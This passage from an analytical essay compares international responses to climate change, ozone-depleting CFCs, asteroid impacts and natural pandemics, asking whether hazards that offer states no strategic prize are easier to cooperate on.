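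Two attempts to turn debate into a resolution failed. The Wire reported that Germany circulated a draft in 2020 but never put it to a vote because China, Russia and the United States were hostile to it. Ireland and Niger tried again in 2021, with more than a hundred other countries as co-sponsors. According to Security Council Report (2021), a research group that follows the Council, the governments of China, India and Russia jointly objected before the vote that a resolution would create a separate process and "sow the seeds of discord" among UN members.

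The Council voted on 13 December 2021, with twelve of its fifteen members in favour, India and Russia against, and China abstaining. As Russia is a permanent member, its vote was a veto. The speeches appear in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*. Russia's delegate, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that the draft would distract from the real causes of conflict. India's, T.S. Tirumurti, said that rich countries wanted to avoid their responsibilities in the climate talks, where they had fallen well short of their funding promises. China's Zhang Jun used the theorists' word when he spoke of the need to avoid the "securitization" of climate issues.

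The veto is weak evidence that a major oil exporter was protecting its prize. The draft contained a request that the Secretary-General take climate risks into account in preventing conflicts, but no request that anybody burn or sell less fuel. An analysis published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, described the draft's main purpose as symbolic. India also voted against it, although India imports most of its oil. The debates fit Hobson and Corry's warning better, since several governments suspected that countries claiming to speak for humanity were pursuing their own interests.

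### Emissions and the 2026 climate conference

Countries negotiate over fossil fuels under the 1992 climate treaty, whose members hold a conference nearly every year. In 2023 the members called for the first time for "transitioning away from fossil fuels" in energy systems. At COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, they could not agree to repeat that call.

Accounts of the failure differ. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the Turkish and Australian presidency proposed a pact without clear references to curbing fossil fuels, and the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) attributes the failure to a small group that blocked any mention of fossil fuels, and describes those who insisted on mentioning them as the majority. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses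 as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU, which threatened to walk out over the wording on fossil fuels while many developing countries were willing to accept the pact.

According to all three accounts, the deal failed over the text on fossil fuels. Many developing countries were also angry about the lack of progress on money. The talks require consensus, so a few exporters can block a text that most members want. There was more progress outside the formal negotiations, where a growing number of countries backed "roadmaps" for moving away from fossil fuels, and about 80 signed up to a global target of getting 35 per cent of final energy use from electricity by 2035.

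Fossil fuel emissions have nearly stopped growing but have not clearly begun to fall. The Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels this year, 0.4 per cent less than in 2025. That drop is well within the margin of error. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5 per cent fall to a 0.6 per cent rise. Part of the drop comes from the conflict in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies and probably caused most of a 1.9 per cent fall in emissions from oil, while emissions from coal rose. With deforestation and other land-use changes included, total emissions rose from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. At that rate, the world will emit enough within four years to pass 1.5°C of warming, the lower of the two limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement.

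### "Energy dominance"

The American government now openly describes the strategic value of fossil fuels. In the White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025), the Trump administration calls restoring "energy dominance" in oil, gas, coal and nuclear power a top strategic priority. It expects cheap energy to create jobs, rebuild industry and help keep the American lead in technologies such as AI. It expects energy exports to deepen ties with allies, reduce the influence of adversaries and, where necessary, allow the United States to "project power".

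The same passage rejects the "climate change" and "Net Zero" ideologies, which the administration accuses of threatening the United States and subsidising its adversaries. This is an unusually clear example of a national framing. It goes beyond putting the nation ahead of the climate and treats the effort to stop warming as the threat, because that effort would help a rival.

A president who dismisses climate science might have written this even if fossil fuels gave no one power, so the previous administration's behaviour is better evidence. Joe Biden's government called climate change a security threat and voted for the 2021 resolution. Yet American oil and gas output reached record highs under Biden. Semafor's *Trump elevates fossil fuels in national security plan* describes how the White House used both fuels to support Europe and weaken Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine,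 which began a little over two months after the Council vote. Replacing Russian gas with American gas did not necessarily add to total emissions, but it gave a government that accepted the humanity framing a strong reason to want plenty of fuel to sell.

### What CFCs were worth

Slovakia's foreign minister, Ján Kubiš, told the Security Council in 2007 that the Montreal Protocol had shown how quickly countries could reverse a global environmental problem once they agreed on targets. It is harder to explain why they agreed.

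The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorine released from CFCs in the stratosphere would destroy ozone. The chemicals were useful because they did not burn, poison people or react with much at ground level. They were used to cool refrigerators and car air conditioners, make foam and clean electronic circuits. In the 1980s an American industry group estimated that goods and services worth about 28 billion dollars a year depended on them. The market for the chemicals themselves was much smaller. DuPont, the largest producer, sold roughly 600 million dollars' worth of CFCs a year, about 2 per cent of its sales.

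None of this made any country much stronger than another. The closest thing to a military use involved halons, related chemicals that put out fires in aircraft, warships and tanks. The negotiators at Montreal restricted halons less than CFCs, only freezing their production. But by 1992 governments had agreed to end halon production in rich countries sooner than CFC production, and armed forces relied on stockpiles where they had no substitute. Military usefulness did not prevent governments from restricting halons, perhaps because every army lost the same convenience, so none lost an advantage over the others.

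There was some commercial rivalry between American and European companies. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while European companies still sold them. During the negotiations, some Europeans suspected that DuPont wanted a treaty because it had substitutes ready to sell. American producers expected stricter rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones. This rivalry made the treaty easier to reach, because a company that must accept limits benefits when its competitors must accept them too.

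### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier, though researchers had not yet proved that CFCs caused it. The signatories promised to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 replaced this target with a complete phase-out, which rich countries were to finish by 1996.

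Substitutes made this possible, but nobody was selling them on a large scale in 1987. DuPont had cut back its research on them in the early 1980s because they would cost more than CFCs and no customer would pay extra unless a rule required it. The company resumed the work in 1986, when it also came out in favour of international limits, and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. The prospect of substitutes made limits acceptable, and the limits then created a market for them. Some users did not need a new chemical. Electronics companies, for example, learned to clean circuits with water or to skip the cleaning.

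The prize that CFCs offered was therefore separable from the harm, because people could keep drinks cold without damaging the ozone layer. Many of the replacements are strong greenhouse gases, however, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

The American government's estimates, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), made the decision easier still. The Environmental Protection Agency put the cost of the Protocol to the United States at about 21 billion dollars and the benefit at about 3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the cost would have been the same and the benefit still about 1.4 trillion. On those figures, acting alone would have returned some 65 dollars for every dollar spent, so the United States had little need to worry about whether its rivals would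 cheat.

Some countries had less to gain, and the Protocol used trade restrictions to get them to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later also products that contained them. A country that made refrigerators for export lost few customers by staying out while few others had joined. Once its main markets were members, staying out meant that it could not sell them refrigerators cooled with CFCs, and joining became the cheaper choice. Each new member increased the pressure on those still outside. Barrett, whose work on public goods the prize argument also uses, regards these trade measures as a main reason the treaty held.

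Poorer countries got ten more years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid their extra costs. China and India, which had refused to join without such a fund, joined soon afterwards. Every UN member had ratified the Protocol by 2009, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover in the 2060s.

Similar trade measures would be much harder to apply to fossil fuels, because almost everything a country exports is made using some fossil energy. The EU has introduced a limited version, a charge on the carbon emitted in making some imports, such as steel and cement. Developing countries attacked it at Antalya as a unilateral trade measure, according to Chatterjee and Kung.

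### Owners and costs as rival explanations

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that governments adopt climate policies, or fail to, regardless of what other countries do and whether or not a treaty exists to stop free-riding. They see climate politics as mainly a fight between domestic groups that would gain from a policy and groups that would lose. If they are right, there is a problem with the fourth step of the prize argument, which says that a state loses more by holding back when a rival does not.

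In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021), Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale describe a conflict between people who own things that climate policy would make worthless, such as oil fields and coal plants, and people who own things that climate change would ruin, such as houses on a low coast. Compromise is so difficult because both sides are defending their livelihoods. The balance between them shifts as the value of their assets rises or falls.

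The ozone case fits this account well. DuPont could stop making CFCs and sell the replacements, but the owner of an oil field cannot turn it into a wind farm. The American record in the Security Council also fits. The United States opposed the German draft in 2020 and supported the Irish and Nigerien one in 2021. The strategic value of its oil had hardly changed in between, but the president had changed, and with him the domestic groups that had influence.

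Oil companies fight for their interests. *'All hands on deck'* (Lefebvre and Bikales, 2026) reported that in August 2026 oil executives and White House officials worked together to head off any move by Trump to curb petroleum exports. But such a curb would have kept fuel in the country rather than in the ground, so the episode is better evidence of the industry's influence than of why climate policy fails.

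The Royal Navy's switch to oil is evidence against the view that domestic owners decide such matters. In 1912 Britain had many wealthy coal owners and very little oil, but the navy chose foreign oil over Welsh coal because of the German fleet. This shows a strategic prize prevailing over a powerful domestic industry. Because the choice was between two fossil fuels, it cannot show what would happen if a government had to give up both. In countries such as Saudi Arabia, where the state owns the oil, there is little point in separating the two explanations, because the revenue the owner would lose also pays for the army.

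Cost is the simplest explanation, and for the early years of climate policy it may be nearly enough. Sunstein cites an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that set limits for rich countries, would cost the United States 325 billion dollars and bring it 12 billion in benefits. A government could reject the agreement on those grounds alone, without considering its rivals. Clean energy has become cheaper and the expected damage from climate change has risen since that estimate was made, which strengthens the case for action, but the estimate reflects what many American politicians believed at the time.

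The slowness of the harm is a less convincing explanation. CFCs can stay in the atmosphere for a century, and most of the people the Protocol will save from skin cancer had not been born when governments signed it. Voters and leaders accepted a small immediate cost for a very large benefit much later, though they might have refused a large cost.

Cost and rivalry are also hard to separate because expensive limits matter more when a competitor is exempt from them. In 1997 the US Senate resolved, 95 to 0, that the country should not sign a climate agreement that would seriously harm its economy, or one that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones. The second condition makes sense only if senators cared about fairness or about losing ground to competitors, since a purely domestic cost would have been the same whatever China had to do. Some senators may still have cared only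 about the expense.

The basic contrast between the two hazards can be explained without fossil fuels' value as a strategic prize. CFCs were cheap to replace, their main producer could profit from the change, and the United States would have gained by acting alone. The prize does help explain why governments want fuel to sell as well as fuel to burn, which cost alone does not explain. Cheaper energy at home would be reason enough to drill, but under its current strategy, the United States also values exports for their effects on other countries.

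### Clean technology as a rival prize

The prices of solar power and batteries have fallen by about 90% since 2010. In many countries, the cheapest new source of electricity is now one that doesn't burn fuel, so limiting fossil fuels conflicts much less with keeping costs down than it did when the Senate voted.

Solar panels also make a country less vulnerable to its foreign suppliers. A country that runs on imported gas can lose its supply within weeks if the seller stops deliveries or a war closes a shipping route. If it loses access to new foreign solar panels, the ones it has already installed will still produce electricity for another twenty years or more. The oil shock of 2026 has given importers a fresh reason to care about this, and buying solar panels now often helps them both secure their energy supply and burn less fossil fuel.

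Clean technology is also a prize for the country that makes it. China makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and most of its batteries. According to the Global Carbon Budget, China accounts for half of the emissions that renewable energy and electric vehicles avoid worldwide. Semafor's *The China-sized hole in Trump's security plan* describes low-carbon technologies as a bulwark of China's security strategy that is largely missing from the American one. A race to build solar panels is more like a race for vaccines than a race for bombs, because what each side produces reduces the danger.

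Countries that are losing this race could also become more opposed to climate policy. The White House complains that such policy subsidises adversaries, presumably because China makes so much of the equipment. An American government that believed this could decide to defend oil and gas for as long as possible, since the United States leads in that part of the energy business. The same rivalry can therefore push China towards clean power and the United States away from it.

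A country that builds clean power does not necessarily burn less coal. Solar and wind power and electric vehicles cover about two-thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand, according to the Global Carbon Budget, and fossil fuels still supply much of the rest. China's emissions from coal are set to rise by 0.3 per cent in 2026, and India's total fossil emissions by 4.4 per cent. A country can also meet the Antalya target for electricity with power from coal. About 80 governments were willing to commit to that target, but the conference could not agree on a sentence about giving up fossil fuels.

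Armed forces will probably be among the last to stop using oil. Batteries are still much too heavy for the energy they store to power a fighter jet or a destroyer across an ocean. Oil therefore has no good substitute yet for powering warships, which is what Churchill wanted it for, except nuclear reactors in the largest ships and submarines.

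## Asteroids

An asteroid on course for Earth is no use to anyone, and no army or industry loses anything if it misses. If the prize argument is right, asteroids should be one of the easiest hazards for governments to handle together.

Sagan and Ostro (1994) estimated in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* that the impact of an object about 1.5 kilometres wide would probably kill more than a billion people, and that the chance of such an impact in the next century was one in a few thousand. Averaged over the long intervals between impacts, the toll came to about 3,000 deaths a year, at a time when tobacco was killing three million a year. A government that went by averages alone would deal with smoking first, even though smoking, unlike a large impact, cannot end civilization.

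### Finding, warning and deflecting

Astronomers photograph the sky night after night and look for points of light that move against the stars. They send the positions to a clearing house, the Minor Planet Center. Three groups, including one at NASA and one at the European Space Agency (ESA), then calculate the orbits independently.

The United Nations recommended setting up the two bodies that coordinate the rest. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links the observers, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies that could help deflect an asteroid. According to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), IAWN had 61 signatories from 28 countries, including independent astronomers and large institutions. SMPAG had 20 members by October 2025, according to the Global Challenges Foundation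 (2025).

IAWN issues a warning when the chance of an impact exceeds 1 per cent and the object is more than about 10 metres wide. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) passes the warning to every member state. SMPAG becomes active at the same probability, but only for objects more than 50 metres wide. It can recommend a mission but cannot require one. The American and Chinese space agencies both attended SMPAG's meeting in February 2025, even though Congress had restricted NASA's direct dealings with China in 2011.

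A small push can deflect an asteroid if it is made early enough. If a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second, multiplying that change by ten years gives a shift of about 3,000 kilometres. The real shift can be about three times as large, because the new speed also changes how long each orbit takes. That would be about 9,000 kilometres, which is more than the Earth's radius. One country with a suitable spacecraft and enough notice could therefore protect everyone, so asteroid defence belongs among the public goods that a single state can supply in Barrett's scheme.

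A single state may be able to deflect an asteroid, but other states have reason to care how it does so, because too weak a push might only move the point of impact from one country to another. According to UNOOSA's (2021) summary of legal work done for SMPAG, the general rules on responsibility and liability apply if a mission fails and causes damage.

### The asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late December 2024. On 29 January 2025 IAWN formally warned that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. IAWN's *Potential Asteroid Impact Notification* (2025) gave the probability as 1.3 per cent and the asteroid's width as 40 to 90 metres. At the upper end of that range, the blast could do damage up to 50 kilometres away. No other asteroid had met the criteria for such a warning since the UN endorsed the system in 2015, according to the Global Challenges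 Foundation's *Near-Earth asteroids*.

The estimate rose to 1.9 per cent in the first half of February and peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February. Three days later it was below 1 per cent, and by 23 February it had dropped to 0.004 per cent, or one chance in 26,000. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear the next day.

Early observations leave a wide range of possible paths, and new ones narrow it, so the estimated probability of impact can rise even though the asteroid has not changed course. Suppose the asteroid could cross anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth, nearly 13,000 kilometres across, takes up about 1.3 per cent of that line. If new observations halve the line and the Earth is still on it, the probability doubles. It drops to almost nothing only when the shortened line no longer includes the Earth, so the estimate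 often rises just before an impact is ruled out.

The warning bodies did little more than watch and report, which was sensible given what they knew. SMPAG concluded at its meeting on 5 and 6 February that it was too early to act, because the asteroid might have been smaller than the group's 50-metre threshold and astronomers could keep observing it until April. IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025) records an agreement to issue another formal notice if the probability of impact passed 10 per cent, the level at which governments would start to plan for an impact on the ground.

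The possible impact sites lay in a band across the eastern Pacific, northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa, the Arabian Sea and South Asia. The United States and Europe, which had the most experience with deflection, were outside it. India, the leading space power in the band, had only just joined SMPAG as an observer. If the probability had kept climbing, the Americans and Europeans would have had to decide how much to spend on protecting other people, but an impact was ruled out before they faced that decision.

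When the asteroid faded from view that spring, it still had a 4 per cent chance of hitting the Moon, and an impact could have endangered satellites around the Earth. Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to see it again, but a team found two brief opportunities to observe it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* describes. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* reports that the asteroid will pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800.

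### DART, Hera and the Chinese test

NASA had already shown that a spacecraft could move an asteroid. On 26 September 2022 its 580-kilogram DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos at 6.1 kilometres per second. Dimorphos is about 150 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth. The collision shortened Dimorphos's nearly twelve-hour orbit by about 33 minutes.

That was more than models had predicted. Debris flying off the surface pushes an asteroid the other way, as exhaust pushes a rocket. The size of this extra push depends on what the asteroid is made of and how firmly it holds together. Engineers cannot plan a real deflection with confidence until they understand this effect, so ESA sent a second spacecraft, Hera, to examine the damage. ESA's *Destination in sight* (2026) describes the aim as a "well-understood and potentially repeatable" technique.

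Hera reached the asteroids Didymos and Dimorphos in November 2026. Astronomy Now's *NASA's spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA's Hera reveals* (2026) reports a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos. Dimorphos used to keep one face towards Didymos, as the Moon does towards the Earth, but it now tumbles chaotically. Hundreds of boulders, some as big as washing machines, move around the pair. Hera will study the crater more closely over the coming months.

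China is preparing its own asteroid deflection test for launch in December 2027. *China targets its first planetary defense test mission* (Jones, 2024) described a plan to send an observer and an impactor on the same rocket. The target has changed several times. ISS Tracker's *China signals new target for 2027 asteroid deflection test* reports that a senior rocket designer showed a slide in 2026 naming the asteroid 2016 WP8 as the target, though China has not officially confirmed the choice. The asteroid may be no more than 40 metres wide, according to China in Space's *China's First Asteroid Deflection Test Mission to Begin in Late 2027*.

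Prestige may be part of the reason for the Chinese mission, since a country that only wanted the data could wait for Hera's. Either way, a second country will have practice at deflecting asteroids, which makes everyone on Earth a little safer.

### The power to aim an asteroid

Sagan and Ostro thought that deflection might be more dangerous than the asteroids. A country that can push an asteroid off a collision course can also push a harmless one onto one. They accepted that this was harder, but not by orders of magnitude. They and two colleagues calculated that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer the asteroid 1991 OA into the Earth in 2070.

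Better surveys would add to the danger. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids at least a kilometre across that crossed the Earth's orbit, and only about one of these a century would come close enough for such an attack. The full population was probably around 2,000, so with a complete catalogue an attacker could expect about twenty candidates a century.

Sagan and Ostro still supported a survey, but they wanted governments to wait until they found a threatening asteroid before developing the means to deflect it. A good survey would probably give decades of warning, so governments would lose almost nothing by waiting. Developing the technology early would create a risk of misuse probably much greater than the natural risk of an impact. They worried most about a tyrant or a fanatic, and recalled that in 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany itself.

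Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, an analysis written for philanthropists, argues that asteroids would be close to useless as weapons. The attacker would have to wait for a suitable asteroid, and its slow approach would be hard to hide. A defender could push it away again, which would be easier than aiming it at a target, because any path that misses the Earth will do. A RAND study cited in the analysis found that even a small asteroid would take months to arrive after the decision to use it. A large one would also ruin territory that the attacker might want, and perhaps the attacker's own country.

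This reply is convincing about governments, the actors that matter for the prize argument. A state with nuclear missiles gains almost nothing from a slower weapon that it can use only once. The reply is less convincing about fanatics. According to the analysis, they would prefer cheaper weapons, such as contagious germs, but that assumes they choose weapons for convenience, which they may not. Even so, today's technology would be little help to them. A kilometre-wide asteroid has nearly 300 times the volume of Dimorphos, so a blow like DART's would barely move it.

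Deflection might have a commercial use. Sagan and Ostro mention proposals to steer asteroids into orbit around the Earth and mine them for platinum and similar metals. This prize could be separated from the hazard, because a mining company would want its asteroid to stay safely in orbit.

### Warheads kept for asteroids

Nuclear weapons offer the strongest push for deflecting an asteroid, and some people who make them have taken an interest in asteroids. Sagan and Ostro noticed this in 1994, after the end of the Cold War had cut defence budgets. They complained that a three-day workshop at Los Alamos on intercepting asteroids had produced no clear statement that the technology might be dangerous.

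Twenty years later the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined how the government was dismantling its retired warheads. It reported that officials were keeping uranium-bearing components from one type of warhead while senior officials considered using them against asteroids. The government had already declared these components surplus and had planned to start taking them apart in fiscal year 2015. The weapons laboratories called the component an "irreplaceable national asset".

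Asteroids were probably not the main reason for keeping warhead parts. The government was keeping other components of the same kind as spares for refurbished weapons, as insurance against ageing and as a reserve of enriched uranium. But the episode shows how a hazard that offers no strategic prize, such as asteroids, can become an argument for keeping one that offers a very large prize, such as nuclear weapons. An article in Scientific American rejected that argument. It predicted that the need to keep nuclear devices ready for asteroids would virtually disappear after 2020, as surveys found most of the large asteroids and alternatives to nuclear devices improved.

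Using a nuclear device in space would also be a legal problem. Koplow's *Possible Use of a Nuclear Explosive Device in a Planetary Defense Mission* identifies two main obstacles. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids putting nuclear weapons in Earth orbit or stationing them in space. A warhead launched directly at an asteroid might arguably avoid that rule, but the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty also forbids nuclear explosions in space, even when they are not weapon tests. Yet *Nuclear Devices for Planetary Defense* (2020), a paper in NASA's archive, points out that some of the most promising ways to deflect or break up an asteroid need a nuclear device.

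*Planetary Defense* (2018), a law article, discusses several ways around the ban, including a plea of necessity, withdrawal from the treaties and authorisation by the UN Security Council. It also considers whether a government might use asteroids as a pretext, which could be hard to determine in an emergency. Any permanent member of the Council could veto an authorisation, a power that Baruch and Gromyko argued over in 1946.

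### Cooperation at low cost

Rivalry has done little to obstruct asteroid defence, as the prize argument predicts. But cooperation has required few sacrifices. Astronomers share observations that they would mostly want to make anyway, and no government has had to give up a weapon or an industry. DART cost about 325 million dollars, roughly the price of four fighter jets. No country has had to stop a large impact, so nobody knows how well the arrangements would work if one agency had to risk billions of dollars, or if the only workable method was a nuclear explosion.

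Asteroids are also a poor example of successful macrosecuritization, because governments have taken no extraordinary measures against them and have left the matter mostly to space agencies and astronomers. Sagan and Ostro hoped that asteroids, as a "common enemy to all nations", might eventually help to unify humanity, but the hazard has been too remote to test that hope.

Even small amounts of funding are sometimes hard to secure. SMPAG has a legal group that studies who must act against an asteroid, who may decide and who is liable if something goes wrong. Funding for the group's coordinator ran out in August 2024. In February 2025, while the estimated risk from 2024 YR4 was still rising, SMPAG's chair was asking members to help pay for the work.

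## Natural pandemics

Like an asteroid, a natural pandemic offers states no strategic prize, but no single country can stop one on everyone's behalf. Every government, including those that have few doctors or are fighting a civil war, has to find cases, report them and keep the sick from infecting others. States did this well against smallpox and badly against COVID-19, so the lack of a prize is not enough to make them act for humanity.

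### Smallpox and the Cold War

Smallpox killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. That is more than twice the death toll of all the century's wars, as the historian Erez Manela points out in *A Pox on Your Narrative*. A good vaccine had existed since 1796, and by the 1950s the disease was almost gone from Europe and North America. It remained common in South Asia, Africa, Indonesia and Brazil.

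In 1953 the head of the World Health Organization proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide. The United States thought the project too expensive and complicated, according to the Science History Institute's *Political Ills*, and the Soviet Union had walked out of the organisation. The Soviets returned, and in 1958 their deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, made the proposal again and offered 25 million doses a year of a freeze-dried vaccine that remained stable in hot climates.

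The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936, but travellers from neighbouring countries still brought in hundreds of cases a year. Zhdanov argued that one worldwide campaign would cost less than vaccinating every country's population forever. The proposal was also a bid for influence. The United States was funding a WHO malaria campaign in which the Soviets had no part, and it showed little interest in a Soviet rival. The WHO adopted the smallpox programme in 1959 but gave it only $100,000 to $200,000 a year and five professional staff. Rivalry helped delay the campaign for years, while smallpox killed up to two million people annually.

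The American position changed in 1965. Mosquitoes had grown resistant to the insecticide DDT, so the malaria campaign was failing, and the Vietnam War was damaging the country's reputation in poorer countries. President Lyndon Johnson wanted a cheap and uncontroversial way to show goodwill, and promised American help in ending smallpox by 1975. A properly funded campaign began in January 1967 under an American, Donald Henderson. The Soviets had wanted a Russian in charge, but they told Henderson they had checked his background and would support him. When some Soviet vaccine proved defective, Henderson settled the matter privately to spare them embarrassment.

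At first the staff tried to vaccinate nearly everyone. They later found it more effective to search for outbreaks and vaccinate the people around each one. The last naturally occurring case appeared in Somalia in October 1977.

The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of smallpox vaccine, by Manela's count. *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the Soviet Union with 1.4 billion, which matches Manela's figure for the doses the Soviets gave directly to other countries. International donors spent $98 million from 1967 to 1979, and countries with the disease spent $200 million, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*.

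Eradicating smallpox saved the United States money. CSIS puts the American contribution at 32 million dollars, when the country was spending 15 to 20 million a year on keeping smallpox out. On those figures, it recovered its money in about two years. The Center for Global Development puts the cost of American vaccinations much higher, at 93 million dollars in 1968 alone, and nine Americans died that year from complications of the vaccine. Cooperation was also safe, because if the Soviet Union had stopped sending vaccine, the campaign would have stalled but the United States would have been no weaker against its rival than before. By contrast, a country that gave up its atomic bombs in 1946 and was then cheated would have been in serious danger.

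### Rivals who could share the credit

Johnson framed smallpox as a threat to humanity when he told the world that no country was safe from it while it existed anywhere. American officials who had to justify such health programmes at home often used a national framing. One official set aside "all soft-spoken questions of humanity and brotherhood" and argued that disease and poverty were the best breeding ground for communism. The two framings supported the same campaign. This is hard to reconcile with Sears's theory, in which they compete and the national one leads to failure, but it fits the view of Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells that the measures a government takes matter more than whom it claims to protect.

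Credit for the programme was the one thing the superpowers could not easily share. Manela suggests that the WHO solved this by taking the credit itself, since neither government would have conceded it to the other. Manela and CSIS both stress that political leaders gave the programme little attention after approving it. Doctors and mid-level officials ran it, much as astronomers and space agencies run asteroid defence.

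The extraordinary measures fell mostly on villagers. Manela describes vaccination teams that used legal pressure, payments and occasionally force. One team in India broke into a tribal leader's home at night and vaccinated him after a violent struggle. He believed he had a religious duty to resist. Coercion was not typical, as the programme relied on more than 150,000 local health workers and most people accepted the vaccine. But Hobson and Corry's question about who decides what protecting humanity requires applies even to this successful programme.

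The biology of smallpox greatly helped the campaign to eradicate it. The disease had no animal host, nearly everyone who caught it developed an obvious rash, and one vaccination protected a person for at least a decade. The campaign against malaria failed, even though it had generous American funding and malaria offered no more of a strategic prize than smallpox. CSIS counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, of which only the one against smallpox has succeeded. The absence of a prize therefore cannot by itself explain that success, though it may explain why the superpowers were willing to try.

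### The quarrel over a ceasefire

COVID-19 led to some of the most drastic peacetime measures in modern history, including border closures, school closures and stay-at-home orders. National governments took nearly all of these measures. In securitization theory's terms, the virus became a security issue in many countries but not for humanity as a whole.

On 23 March 2020 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a worldwide ceasefire so that countries at war could fight the virus instead. Armed groups in almost a dozen countries had responded favourably by early April. The Security Council then spent three months arguing over a resolution to support his call.

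Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020) recounts that no Security Council member opposed a ceasefire in principle. Britain, Russia and the United States sought and won an exception for operations against terrorists. A dispute about blame caused the long delay. The United States at first demanded that any text refer to the "Wuhan virus", after the Chinese city where doctors found the first cases. It also refused any mention of the WHO, which President Donald Trump accused of favouring China and whose funding he had suspended in April. China wanted to block criticism of its own conduct and saw a chance to embarrass the United States for abandoning the WHO.

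In May 2020, American and Chinese diplomats in New York were ready to accept an indirect reference to the WHO in a Security Council resolution on COVID-19, but Washington rejected the deal. The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2532 on 1 July, 111 days after the WHO declared a pandemic, according to the United Nations' *Stalled Security Council resolution adopted* (2020). UN Peacekeeping noted that the text does not name the WHO. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, still complained that "a certain council member" had insisted on a unilateral stance, according to the Belt and Road Portal's *Security Council resolution on COVID-19 is victory of multilateralism* (2020).

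According to the United Nations' *Security Council Underlines Support for Secretary-General's Global Ceasefire Appeal* (2020), the resolution demanded an immediate end to fighting in every conflict on the Council's agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. It had almost no practical effect. A month later, only one armed group, Colombia's National Liberation Army, had cited it in offering a truce, and the Colombian government rejected the offer.

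It is hard to say how much harm the quarrel between China and the United States did. By July many of the groups that had welcomed Guterres's ceasefire appeal were fighting again, but Crisis Group concedes that there were strong reasons to doubt that a prompt resolution would have kept them from doing so. The Council also had few tools against a disease that had already reached every inhabited continent. Still, China and the United States delayed a ceasefire that would have required neither to give up anything it much wanted to keep.

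In 2014, the United States and China worked together against Ebola in West Africa. The Security Council united behind the effort, which the United States largely coordinated. Ebola, like COVID-19, offered no strategic prize, so the prize argument cannot explain why the response in 2020 was different. Relations between Washington and Beijing had grown much worse by 2020. Neither government could plausibly have been blamed for Ebola, but COVID-19 had begun in China and was killing large numbers of Americans in an election year, which gave each government a reason to accuse the other.

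Fear of blame also discourages governments from reporting a disease. The first country to announce a new virus may lose trade and tourists before anyone has confirmed the danger. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of countries banned travellers from southern Africa within days, though the variant was already spreading elsewhere. A government that expects such treatment has a reason to delay reporting, even though it gains nothing from the disease.

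### Who got the vaccines

Companies and universities produced effective COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the outbreak. Rich countries had ordered most of the early supply in advance, often before anyone knew which vaccines would work. The figures that followed were extremely unequal:

| Date | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Ten countries had given 75% of all vaccinations | 130 countries had not received a dose |
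| April 2021 | Over 87% of 700 million doses | 0.2% of doses in low-income countries |
| January 2022 | 77% of people in the wealthiest countries had at least one dose | Under 10% of people in low-income countries had one |

Guterres gave the first set of figures to the Security Council, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. The second comes from the WHO through UN News (2021), and the third from *World surpasses 10bn vaccine doses administered* (2022). By then the United States had given about 85 million booster shots, five times the total number of doses given in Nigeria. The epidemiologist Madhukar Pai called the ten billion doses "a triumph of science but a complete failure of global solidarity".

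Most of this inequality had little to do with great-power rivalry. Canada ordered several doses for each of its citizens because its government answered to them, not because it was competing with Nigeria for power. When vaccine is scarce, governments put their own people first whether or not they have rivals. A promise to share would have lost governments votes and, as ministers saw it, led to more deaths at home.

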